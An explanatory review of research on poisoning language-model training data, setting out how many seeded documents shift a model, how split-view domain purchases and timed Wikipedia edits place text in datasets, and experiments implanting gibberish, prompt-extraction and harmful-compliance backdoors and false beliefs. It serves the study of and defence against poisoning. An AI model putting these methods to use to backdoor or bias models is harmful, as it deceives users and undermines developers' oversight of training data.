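# How many poisoned or seeded documents it takes to shift a language model, and how the number scales with corpus size

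## What is being counted: documents, tokens and shares of a corpus

Data poisoning means putting text into a model's training data to change what the model does. Large language models are open to it because their developers train them largely on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Researchers have stated the amount of text an attacker needs both as a share of the training data and as a number of documents. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly poisoned 0.1% of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough for a simple effect at every size they tested. In a corpus of the size developers now use, 0.1% is more than 10,000 times as much text as 250 documents.

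In experiments, a *poisoned document* is a training document written to change what a model does or believes. A *seeded document* is something a person publishes on the open web in the hope that future models will train on it. Experimenters know exactly how many poisoned documents went into the training data, but someone who seeds the web doesn't know how many of their documents did, so experimental numbers don't apply directly to the web.

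### From web pages to a trained model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text, called the corpus. Tokens are the pieces that software cuts text into before a model processes it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes them as "roughly, chunks of words". *Manacá-1B* (2026), which documents a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, estimates about four characters per token. An English token is on average a little shorter than a word.

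Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it usable. The developers of Olmo 3, an Allen Institute for AI model whose data and code are all public, do this in three steps. They fine-tune the model on example answers, then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Post-training data is small, and developers inspect much of it, but a pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read.

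*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of two models whose weights anyone can download. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion for another recent model, "measured with the Motif tokenizer". Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so corpus sizes from different developers are only roughly comparable.

Olmo 3 is smaller, but its developers show how they built the corpus. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives large parts of the web. Rule-based filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mix used 3.15 billion of these, about one for every eighty at the start. That ratio is not the chance that a distinct text survived, because many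 of the removed documents were extra copies. With academic papers, code and other sources added, the mix holds 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 1,500 tokens per document.

The developers drew that mix from a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, so "corpus size" could mean the size of the mix or of the pool. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, credits developers only for stating the data they used in training, not data they acquired but never used. The same convention makes sense for poisoning, because text left in the pool doesn't affect the model.

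### Four quantities

The first of the four counts is the number of documents somebody publishes, and it is the only one the publisher controls. The second is the number that reach the training corpus, the *poison count*. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) connects the two through an inclusion probability $p$, the chance that an attempt to place text on a page ends with that text in the final corpus. For an attempt to succeed, the page has to accept outside text, the crawler's extracted output has to contain it, and the text has to get through the developer's filters. Getting $n$ poisoned documents into the corpus therefore takes $n/p$ attempts on average. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, 250 documents would take about 250,000 attempts. Either number could answer "how many documents does it take?", so a reported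 figure should specify what it counts.

A document that is counted once in a public collection can also affect several models, because any developer may train on the same files. About 70% of the Motif 3 corpus, for example, comes from a public collection that NVIDIA released.

The third count is the number of times training passes over each document. Developers sometimes repeat the whole corpus. The Manacá-1B corpus has about 20.1 billion distinct tokens, and its developers trained for about 42 billion, so the model saw the average document roughly twice. More often, developers repeat only some documents. Ettinger and colleagues give an illustrative case in which they discard the 40% of documents with the lowest quality scores and repeat the top 5% seven times. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a recipe that uses duplication on the web as a rough sign of quality. A document with two to five copies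 gets a weight of 3, and one with more than a thousand copies gets a weight of 10. Under that recipe, more than a thousand identical poisoned pages would count as one document repeated about ten times. The Olmo 3 recipe discards the copy count altogether.

The last quantity is the *poison rate*, the poisoned tokens as a share of all training tokens. With $n$ documents of average length $L$, each repeated $k$ times, in a training run of $D$ tokens, the rate is

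$$r = \frac{n \times k \times L}{D}$$

If a developer trains on the whole corpus twice, $k$ and $D$ both double, so the rate stays the same, but the model gets twice as many training steps on the poison. If the developer repeats only favoured documents and the poison is among them, the rate rises too. A paper that reports only a rate therefore omits how many times the model trained on the poison, which could matter.

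Poisoned documents also differ in how much poisoned text they contain. Those of Souly and colleagues average 1,680 tokens, close to the length of an ordinary document in the Olmo 3 mix. Graf and colleagues study comments on other people's pages, where the inserted text averages 37.5 words, so each poisoned document is a page of mostly ordinary writing with a few poisoned lines in it. Either kind counts as one document, but the first has on average more than thirty times as many poisoned tokens.

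### The two hypotheses

Suppose for simplicity that each document goes through training once. If an attacker needs a fixed share $r$ of the corpus, the poisoned tokens required are

$$T_{\text{share}} = r \times D$$

and they grow in step with the corpus. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents $n$, the requirement is

$$T_{\text{count}} = n \times L$$

which has no $D$ in it at all. The table converts one into the other at 1,680 tokens per document. In every row the 250 documents are the same 420,000 tokens.

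| Training tokens | 0.1% of them | The same in documents | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 100 million | about 60,000 | 0.00042% |
| 5.93 trillion (Olmo 3) | 5.93 billion | about 3.5 million | 0.000007% |
| 15 trillion | 15 billion | about 9 million | 0.000003% |
| 33 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 33 billion | about 20 million | 0.000001% |

A 0.1% share of the Olmo 3 mix is more than twice as much text as Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, which together supply 2.51 billion tokens of the mix. If the share hypothesis is right at 0.1%, an attacker poisoning a large model has to publish more text than an encyclopedia contains, and the amount required grows with the corpus. If the count hypothesis is right, 250 documents are enough. Those could be written in a weekend, so the difficulty lies in getting them into the corpus.

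An experiment with a single corpus size can't show whether shifting a model takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. While $D$ stays fixed, "0.1%" and "60,000 documents" describe the same files. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so their use of a percentage was a choice of unit and doesn't support the share hypothesis. A test has to vary $D$ and measure whether the number or the share stays constant.

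Experiments usually vary corpus size by following the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model. For a given compute budget, the rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and a model trained this way is called *Chinchilla-optimal*. That means 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion, so a fixed set of poisoned documents is about 22 times more dilute in the larger corpus. But larger models also tend to learn more from each example. If an attack works equally well at both sizes, dilution may have no effect, or the larger model may have compensated for it. Distinguishing these explanations requires extra runs that vary the corpus size while the model size stays fixed.

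Developers also train on far more tokens than the rule recommends. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, around 850 per parameter and some 42 times the recommended amount. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly Chinchilla-optimal for its 1.6 trillion total parameters but more than 670 tokens for each of the 49 billion parameters active for any one token. It isn't obvious which ratio matters for poisoning. Either way, an experiment at 20 tokens per parameter dilutes the poison much less than training a small current model does.

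The true relationship may follow neither formula. If the number of documents grew with the square root of the corpus, for instance, going from 100 billion to 15 trillion tokens would turn 250 documents into about 3,000, which is far from constant and also far from 9 million. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a less regular pattern in fine-tuning, at a much smaller scale, where poisoned examples taught a model to answer one particular person in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62% however much clean data the experimenters added, up to 400,000 examples. This is consistent with the count hypothesis. With 500 poisoned examples, extra clean data did lower the rate once an average batch (the group of examples behind each update of the model) held less than one poisoned example. The minimum of about 500 also appeared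 to depend on the batch size. In a training set of fixed size, the effect first rose and then fell as the poisoned fraction grew, which neither formula predicts. It is unclear how far these results carry over to pretraining, but they are a reason to treat "a constant number" as a claim about the range tested.

### Backdoors, beliefs and personas

So far "the effect" has stood for whatever the attacker wants, and the cost may depend a good deal on what that is.

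A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. A harmless example is a model that writes in English but switches to German after a rare string of characters. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

A *belief shift* changes which factual claim or preference a model favours, with no trigger needed. For example, Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model favour the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Such a shift affects every user who asks about the two rivers, however they phrase the question.

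A *persona shift* is a change in the character, values or self-description that a model shows across many subjects. For example, a model might become equally boastful about its bread recipes, its chess and its tax advice. No single question defines the change, so a tester has to sample widely to find it.

The main reason to expect some attacks to need more poisoned documents than others is *competing text*, meaning ordinary training text on the same subject that teaches something different from the poisoned documents. A trigger string that occurs nowhere else in the corpus has no competing text, so the model can learn what follows it only from the poisoned documents, whether the rest of the corpus is 100 billion tokens or 33 trillion. Poisoned documents about rivers do have competing text, such as the many pages about the Nile already on the web.

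Suppose one token in a million, in any corpus, belongs to text on some subject, and an attacker adds 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the competing text comes to 100,000 tokens, and the poison makes up about 81% of everything on the subject. In a corpus of 15 trillion, the competing text comes to 15 million tokens, and the poison makes up under 3%. If the effect on beliefs depends on the poison's share of the text *on that subject*, then beliefs would follow the share hypothesis while backdoors follow the count hypothesis, and both hypotheses could be true at once. Shifting a belief about an obscure subject would then take nearly as few documents as planting a backdoor. This prediction assumes that a model weighs documents on a subject more or less by volume, which may well be wrong.

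A persona may be hard to shift with poisoned documents, because any passage in which somebody speaks or gives advice has some bearing on character and so competes with them. Post-training then directly shapes how the assistant behaves. But human writing already contains many kinds of character, so poisoned documents might only have to make one of them more likely, which could take fewer documents than teaching the model something new.

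Studies also measure success differently. For backdoors, experimenters usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts that trigger the implanted behaviour. An unpoisoned model scores near zero. For beliefs, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to two opposite statements and counted a success whenever the target statement was more probable. If a model initially rates two printer brands almost equally, a small shift is enough to change the result of that test, and the model may still recommend either brand in conversation. Low counts for both a belief and a backdoor therefore don't necessarily mean that the two were equally easy to implant. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of backdoors and left open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

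## Up to 2023: what it cost to control part of a web-scale dataset

Most early researchers on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could already put files into a training set, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could put files there in the first place. The paper, revised in 2024, describes one method for image datasets and another for Wikipedia. The well-known price of 60 dollars applies only to the image datasets.

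### Datasets made of links

Large image datasets pair pictures with captions, so that a model can learn which words go with which pictures. LAION-5B has five billion pairs, and its pictures take up several hundred terabytes. Maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the pictures from the original sites.

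Users may download a picture years after the maintainers saw it and listed its address, and whoever controls the address can replace the picture in the meantime. When a site owner stops paying for a domain name, anybody can register it and serve new content from the old addresses. The captions don't change, because they are part of the list. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*.

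To measure the exposure, they looked up every domain name in ten datasets. They counted a domain as buyable if it no longer existed and a registrar offered it for sale, then ranked the buyable domains by pictures per dollar. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M for $60 a year. That is 40,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures LAION-400M lists, at 0.15 cents each, or about 75,000 of the pictures in COYO-700M, at 0.08 cents each.

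They also calculated how much of a dataset 1,000 dollars would buy. The last two columns of the table below convert their percentages, which are lower bounds, into numbers of pictures and prices.

| Dataset | Pictures listed | Share for 1,000 dollars | Number of pictures | Price per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 | 0.4 cents |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2.3 billion | 0.02% | 453,000 | 0.2 cents |
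| LAION-1B-nolang | 1.3 billion | 0.02% | 254,000 | 0.4 cents |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | 0.1 cents |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | 0.5 cents |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,400 | 7 cents |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | 38 cents |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 0.17% | 4,400 | 23 cents |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 | 1.64 dollars |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 | 5.21 dollars |

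Pictures in LAION-400M cost more on average at the larger budget because the attacker buys the best-value domains first. FaceScrub has the highest share of pictures for sale, partly because more of an old dataset's domains have expired, but that share is only 610 pictures. The small old datasets are therefore the cheapest to poison if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, while the huge recent ones are cheapest if it needs a fixed number of pictures.

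Fast Company Middle East's *You can poison AI datasets for just $60, a new study shows* gives a different range, 0.02% to 0.79%, for what 10,000 dollars would buy. The revised paper's text gives the same range for 1,000 dollars, although its table lists 0.01% to 0.61%. The 0.02% to 0.79% range is probably left over from an earlier version.

New datasets were vulnerable too. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, Carlini and colleagues found that 0.1% of it was on expired domains costing under 1,000 dollars. The dataset had taken nearly a year to compile, and some of the domains had lapsed in that time.

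### Where the 0.01% came from

The 0.01% benchmark comes from earlier experiments on image models. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP-style models, which learn by matching pictures to captions, on the three million pairs of Conceptual Captions (CC-3M in the table). Before training, they put a small checkerboard patch on 300 pictures, or 0.01% of the dataset, and gave those pictures captions from one chosen category. The trained models then assigned other pictures with the patch to that category about half the time.

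Making a model mislabel one particular picture took far fewer poisoned examples. Three in a dataset of three million, or 0.0001%, worked in 40% of runs. In a dataset of 15 million, the same share, 15 examples, worked in only 20% of runs. Each rate comes from 32 models, so this is roughly 13 successes against 6, and some of the difference may be chance.

Carlini and Terzis also separated the effect of the count from that of the share by keeping the number of patched pictures fixed while varying the dataset from 50,000 to three million examples. The model size stayed the same. With 300 patched pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong at every dataset size, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million examples and weakened at two and three million. So there was already evidence in 2021 that, for images, the count could matter more than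 the share, at least above some minimum count. But the weakening at 75 suggests that this minimum may rise with the size of the dataset.

This result may not apply directly to language models. Training repeated the whole image dataset, including the poisoned pictures, 30 times, whereas language-model developers often use most documents once or twice. The study also measured the backdoor's strength indirectly, by how similar a model's internal representations of two patched pictures were, averaged over eight models at each setting. Model size also mattered, since poisoning never produced a backdoor in a model with one million parameters but always did in one with 30 million.

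If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pictures rather than their share of the dataset, an attacker who needs 300 pictures doesn't need the 40,000 that 60 dollars would buy in LAION-400M. At 0.15 cents each, 300 pictures come to 45 cents. A domain costs more than that, so the real minimum would be the price of one suitable domain.

In their one experiment on this larger dataset, LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model after replacing some pictures in their local copy. They replaced only pictures hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for 1,000 dollars. For each target they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They tried to make the model misidentify the object in each of ten pictures and succeeded for 60%. They also tried to make a safety filter classify ten harmless pictures as unsafe and succeeded for 90%. This attack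 was harder than the 2021 one in one respect, because the attacker could change the pictures but not the captions. They tested only 1,000 replacements per target, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" didn't involve training a language model. Its main result is about control over data, and its evidence that so little data is enough to change a model comes from images. The price doesn't transfer to text either, because somebody who buys an expired domain can change what Common Crawl collects from then on, but not the text already in its archive.

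### Does the labour outweigh the 60 dollars?

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that the effort would probably outweigh the benefit. An attacker has to find the right expired addresses, buy the domains and prepare material in a suitable format. He also doubted that malicious actors would have much practical use for the method.

Much of that work is easy to automate. The dataset lists are public, and Carlini and colleagues checked domains at up to 500 lookups a second. At that rate, checking all 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M takes about three hours. They also prepared the material simply, by copying one picture a thousand times for each target in their experiment.

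The researchers also actually bought six domains from each of the ten datasets. In a workshop talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini said these domains gave them control of 0.01% of each dataset. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received altered data, and it recorded who made each request. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images on their domains for that dataset, so the true number may be higher.

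The paper doesn't count the cost of labour, so the 60 dollars is best read as the cost of the domains alone. A week of a programmer's work would cost far more. But one capable person could have done the work, and most of it only has to be done once. After the lookup script is written, running it on another dataset takes little effort, and controlling 40,000 pictures takes hardly more work than controlling 4,000.

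Togelius's doubt about the benefit is harder to answer. Carlini and colleagues searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner, a domain speculator, had replaced every picture with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they checked a random sample of a few thousand domains and the 700 with the most altered pictures, and found nothing malicious, although the opportunity for an attack had existed for years.

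### Wikipedia snapshots

The method for Wikipedia is closer to how language models get their data. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead offers complete copies for download, twice a month for the English edition, which developers use for training. Anyone can edit an article, and volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes. But if a false sentence is in an article when the copying process reaches it, the sentence stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live article two minutes later.

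The attacker therefore has to place an edit shortly before the copy. Carlini and colleagues found that the process copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. They then used 18 months of editing history to estimate how quickly editors reverted changes. For each article, they combined the chance that an edit would arrive before the copy with the chance that it would survive until then. Averaging across articles, they estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot.

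They call the estimate conservative because it allows only one attempt per article. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that edit limits and IP address bans would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. Those obstacles matter most to someone who needs a large share. English Wikipedia has over six million articles, so 6.5% is around 400,000, while 250 documents would be one article in 25,000.

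Smaller editions were often more exposed, mainly because their copying is easier to predict. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

### From 6.5% of Wikipedia to a share of a corpus

Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a training corpus through Wikipedia alone. They multiplied 6.5% by 4.3%, which they gave as Wikipedia's share of the data behind OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series. They used the result to argue that their own poisoning rate of 0.1% was realistic.

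The 4.3% looks like a mistake. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper that documents this corpus, lists Wikipedia and Wikibooks at 4.3 *billion* tokens out of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. *OLMo* (2024) gives 3.7 billion with a different tokenizer, so the choice of tokenizer can't explain the gap. Using 0.14% lowers the result from 0.27% to about 0.009% of the corpus, less than a tenth of the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues wanted to show was practical. Developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia during training, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but it would take around thirty repetitions to reach 4.3%.

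The calculation also changes units. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of *articles* an attacker could alter, but Zhang and colleagues treated it as a share of *tokens*. The two are equal only if the attacker replaces the entire text of average-length articles. An attacker who adds one sentence to each article poisons far fewer tokens, so even 0.009% is a high estimate.

Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the successor corpus used for Olmo 3. This matches the document counts that Ettinger and colleagues give for the pool of available data. In the mix Ettinger and colleagues trained on, Wikipedia and Wikibooks are about 0.11% of documents but only 0.04% of tokens, because encyclopedia articles are shorter than the average document.

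Differences between corpora are much larger. The table applies the 6.5% estimate to five corpora, on the generous assumption that the attacker replaces whole articles. The shares for BERT, a language model from 2018, and for the Pile, an open text corpus, come from Carlini and colleagues. The OLMo 2 share comes from token counts in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The last three rows include Wikibooks.

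| Corpus | Wikipedia's share | 6.5% of Wikipedia, as a share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| BERT training set | over 75% of words | about 5% |
| The Pile | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Dolma | 0.14% of tokens | 0.009% |
| OLMo 2 mix | 0.09% of tokens | 0.006% |
| Dolma 3 mix | 0.04% of tokens | 0.003% |

Wikipedia's share of training corpora has fallen because the corpora have grown, but 6.5% of the encyclopedia is still about 275,000 documents in the Dolma 3 mix. Graf and colleagues criticise earlier work for concentrating on such a small source and for not checking whether poisoned text survives a developer's filters. Their objection about size is strongest if an attack needs to control a certain share of the corpus. If a few hundred documents are enough, Wikipedia is easily large enough, even though it supplies only 0.04% of the tokens.

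### Defences, and who adopted them

A maintainer can protect a list of links by publishing a cryptographic hash for every picture. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. The downloader can recompute it and discard any picture that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION sets in the table. They also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests their server received.

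Adoption of hash checks is limited because they are optional. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

The reluctance is reasonable because websites often resize and re-encode pictures, and each harmless change breaks the match. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who enforces the check loses almost two thirds of the pictures still online. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a picture to pass it.

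The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no flaw in established security. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks these checks. Both points seem right, but the reply matters more to anyone who trains on these datasets.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a given article will be copied. They estimate that spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles if the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit, since editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. By Carlini and colleagues' estimate, extending this window from five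 minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks correct to a human editor. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that it changed the procedure.

Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, which are harder to protect. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to revert changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many separate sites, which would force an attacker to control more of them, but they leave the details to later work.

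## 2024: experiments with 0.1% of the pretraining data

Carlini and colleagues had shown that an outsider could change part of a training set, but not that this would change a language model trained on it. Testing that is expensive because each comparison requires pretraining a model from scratch. Earlier researchers had therefore poisoned the fine-tuning data instead, since fine-tuning can take a few hours on a handful of processors. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues published what they describe as the first study to poison pretraining data and test whether the effects last through post-training. They tried four attacks, each with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, and three measurably affected the final chat model.

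### Training the models

Zhang and colleagues used the public OLMo code to train models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, about 5% of a full OLMo training run. They trained separate models for each attack and inserted the poisoned documents at random positions. At 0.1% of the training data, the poisoned documents contained 100 million tokens.

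Post-training had two steps, both on clean data. The first was supervised fine-tuning on a public collection of helpful conversations and on the preferred answers from a safety dataset, after a classifier had removed the unsafe ones. The second was preference training on the same two datasets.

The poisoned documents were short chats between a user and an assistant. Developers use different formats to mark the turns of a conversation, and an outsider can't know which format a future model will use. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the chats in the formats of five existing models. None of these matched the format in their own post-training, so an implanted behaviour had to carry over to a new format.

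They called an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after both steps. This standard is low enough to include both attacks that make the model always produce gibberish after the trigger and attacks that make it give the attacker's preferred answer slightly more often.

| Aim | Trigger needed | Measure | Result at 0.1% after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
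| Producing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers that another model finds highly improbable | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Largest share of the prompt copied in ten answers | More copying than a handwritten attack achieved, except in the smallest model |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | No measurable increase |
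| Changing beliefs | No | Share of tests in which the favoured answer is the likelier one | Consistent increase for products and for facts |

### The three backdoors

Each poisoned document for the denial-of-service backdoor paired the trigger with a different string of random characters. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if Meta's Llama 3 8B gave the answer's average token a probability below about 1%. The poisoned models produced gibberish almost every time the prompt contained the trigger. Their other answers were as fluent as those of unpoisoned models, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

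The gibberish attack was the only one the researchers repeated at lower rates, because it was the strongest and each extra rate meant pretraining five more models. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at all five sizes, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%. They report no clear effect at 0.0001%. The gibberish attack therefore needed far less poison than 0.1%, but the study doesn't show whether the other three attacks would also have worked with less.

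The second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which an attacker could use to steal private instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a handwritten request for an unpoisoned model to reveal the same text. The backdoor extracted less than the request did from the 604-million-parameter model but more from the larger ones, and its advantage grew as the attacker sampled more answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

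The third backdoor failed. The poisoned documents showed an assistant complying with harmful requests that contained the trigger, but the finished models were no less safe than unpoisoned ones. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that "conventional safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor". That would have contradicted the "sleeper agents" experiments that Hubinger and colleagues published earlier in 2024, in which safety training mostly failed to remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

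In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation, reporting that the base models couldn't reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training, so post-training had little to remove. The trigger did affect the poisoned models, which often produced incoherent text when the prompt contained it. But complying with a harmful request requires a coherent answer, which these lightly trained models may not have been able to give.

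The failed backdoor is weak evidence that safety training protects against poisoned pretraining data, since the model hadn't learned the behaviour before safety training began. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behaviour needs more poisoned examples than the others, but a more capable model might also learn it from the same number. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Preferences and false facts

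The fourth attack had no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 comparisons. Half were between rival products or companies, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and the researchers picked the favourite in each at random. The other 50 had a correct answer, and the poisoned documents always taught the wrong one, for example that Europe is larger than Africa or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.

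For each comparison, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 50 questions, each with two answers, one favouring each side. They put 40 of the questions into the poisoned documents with the attacker's answers and kept the other 10 for testing. A test counted as a success if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the other answer, by any margin. They then subtracted the success rate of an unpoisoned model of the same size. There were 50 comparisons with 10 test questions each, so an increase of 10 percentage points means that a net 50 of the 500 test results switched to the attacker's answer.

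After both steps of post-training, the poisoned models leaned towards the attacker's side in comparisons of products and of facts. The paper plots the increase for each model size but doesn't state the values. The scale runs to 25 percentage points for both kinds of comparison, so the attack probably changed the result of a quarter of the tests at most. This effect is much weaker than the gibberish backdoor's, although both count as persistent. Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend with model size for either kind of comparison.

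An increase of the same size means something different for products than for facts. Because the attacker's product was chosen at random, an unpoisoned model should favour it about half the time, and its preference between products should often be weak enough for a small shift to reverse. On the factual comparisons, the poison had to counteract whatever the model had learned about continents and animals.

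These models hadn't learned very much, though. Their average scores on eight standard benchmarks were between 47% and 51%, compared with 56% and 63% for the fully trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. A model trained on twenty times as much text would presumably be more confident that Africa is larger than Europe, and that answer would be harder to change.

The factual results have another weakness. The poisoned documents gave the wrong answer to every factual comparison, so a model could have learned to answer such comparisons wrongly in general instead of learning 50 separate falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues tested new questions about the poisoned comparisons but report no tests on comparisons absent from the poison. Those tests would have shown whether the model had learned a general rule. The product results are less open to this objection because the favoured products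 were chosen at random, so no general rule would predict them.

The paper also prints one answer that a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model generated after post-training. Asked whether Texas is larger than California, the model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states. This single example doesn't show how often this happened.

The 0.1% poisoning budget covered all the comparisons together, so each one received at least a million tokens, or about 0.001% of the corpus. The gibberish backdoor still clearly worked at that share. Per belief, the attack may have used no more text than a backdoor needs, though it achieved less. A million tokens is also more than twice the 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

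Most of those tokens must have been repetition. A hundred comparisons with 40 questions each make only 4,000 distinct dialogues, and the one the paper prints in full has 18 words. Even if each dialogue had 100 tokens, it would have appeared about 250 times. If every dialogue were its own web page, a developer who removes exact duplicates would delete nearly all of them, and an attacker would have to write far more varied text to reach the same number of tokens. Varied text might also work better, in which case the attacker would need less of it.

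Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much ordinary text in the corpus discussed the things they compared. Their experiment therefore can't test the competing-text argument's prediction that a belief with little competing text is easier to shift.

### A hundred examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning studies from the same period reported much smaller numbers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a pretrained Google model, to follow written instructions, and tried to make it treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. The training data came from ten datasets on sentiment and toxic language, with about 500 examples from each.

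The poisoned examples were hostile texts that contained the name and were labelled "positive". With 100 of them, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the name, in tests from 13 tasks that weren't in the training data. An attacker who could use only correctly labelled examples would do worse. With examples chosen because they were only just positive, the rate was 55.6% for 100 examples, 71.6% for 200 and 77.6% for 400.

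The 100 mislabelled examples made up about 2% of this training set, and training made ten passes over the set. After two passes, they had produced an error rate of only 21.4%. Someone who places 100 documents in a pretraining corpus can't expect a similar result, because the model may read each document only once, among billions of others.

Wan and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples could matter less than the variety of tasks they covered. In a second experiment, they used 756 poisoned examples to try to make the model fail at any task whenever the name appeared. When the 756 examples all belonged to two tasks, the model's score on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost when the name was inserted. When the examples covered 36 tasks, the score fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points, depending on the training run.

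The first experiment falls between a backdoor and a belief shift. It has a trigger, but the trigger is an ordinary name, so the behaviour affects everyone who writes about that subject. The method even made the model treat a phrase that insults an actor as praise. Wan and colleagues conclude that 100 examples can override what a model has learned about a phrase in pretraining. This is encouraging for an attacker who wants to change beliefs, but the model saw the examples after pretraining, in a small dataset with little to contradict them.

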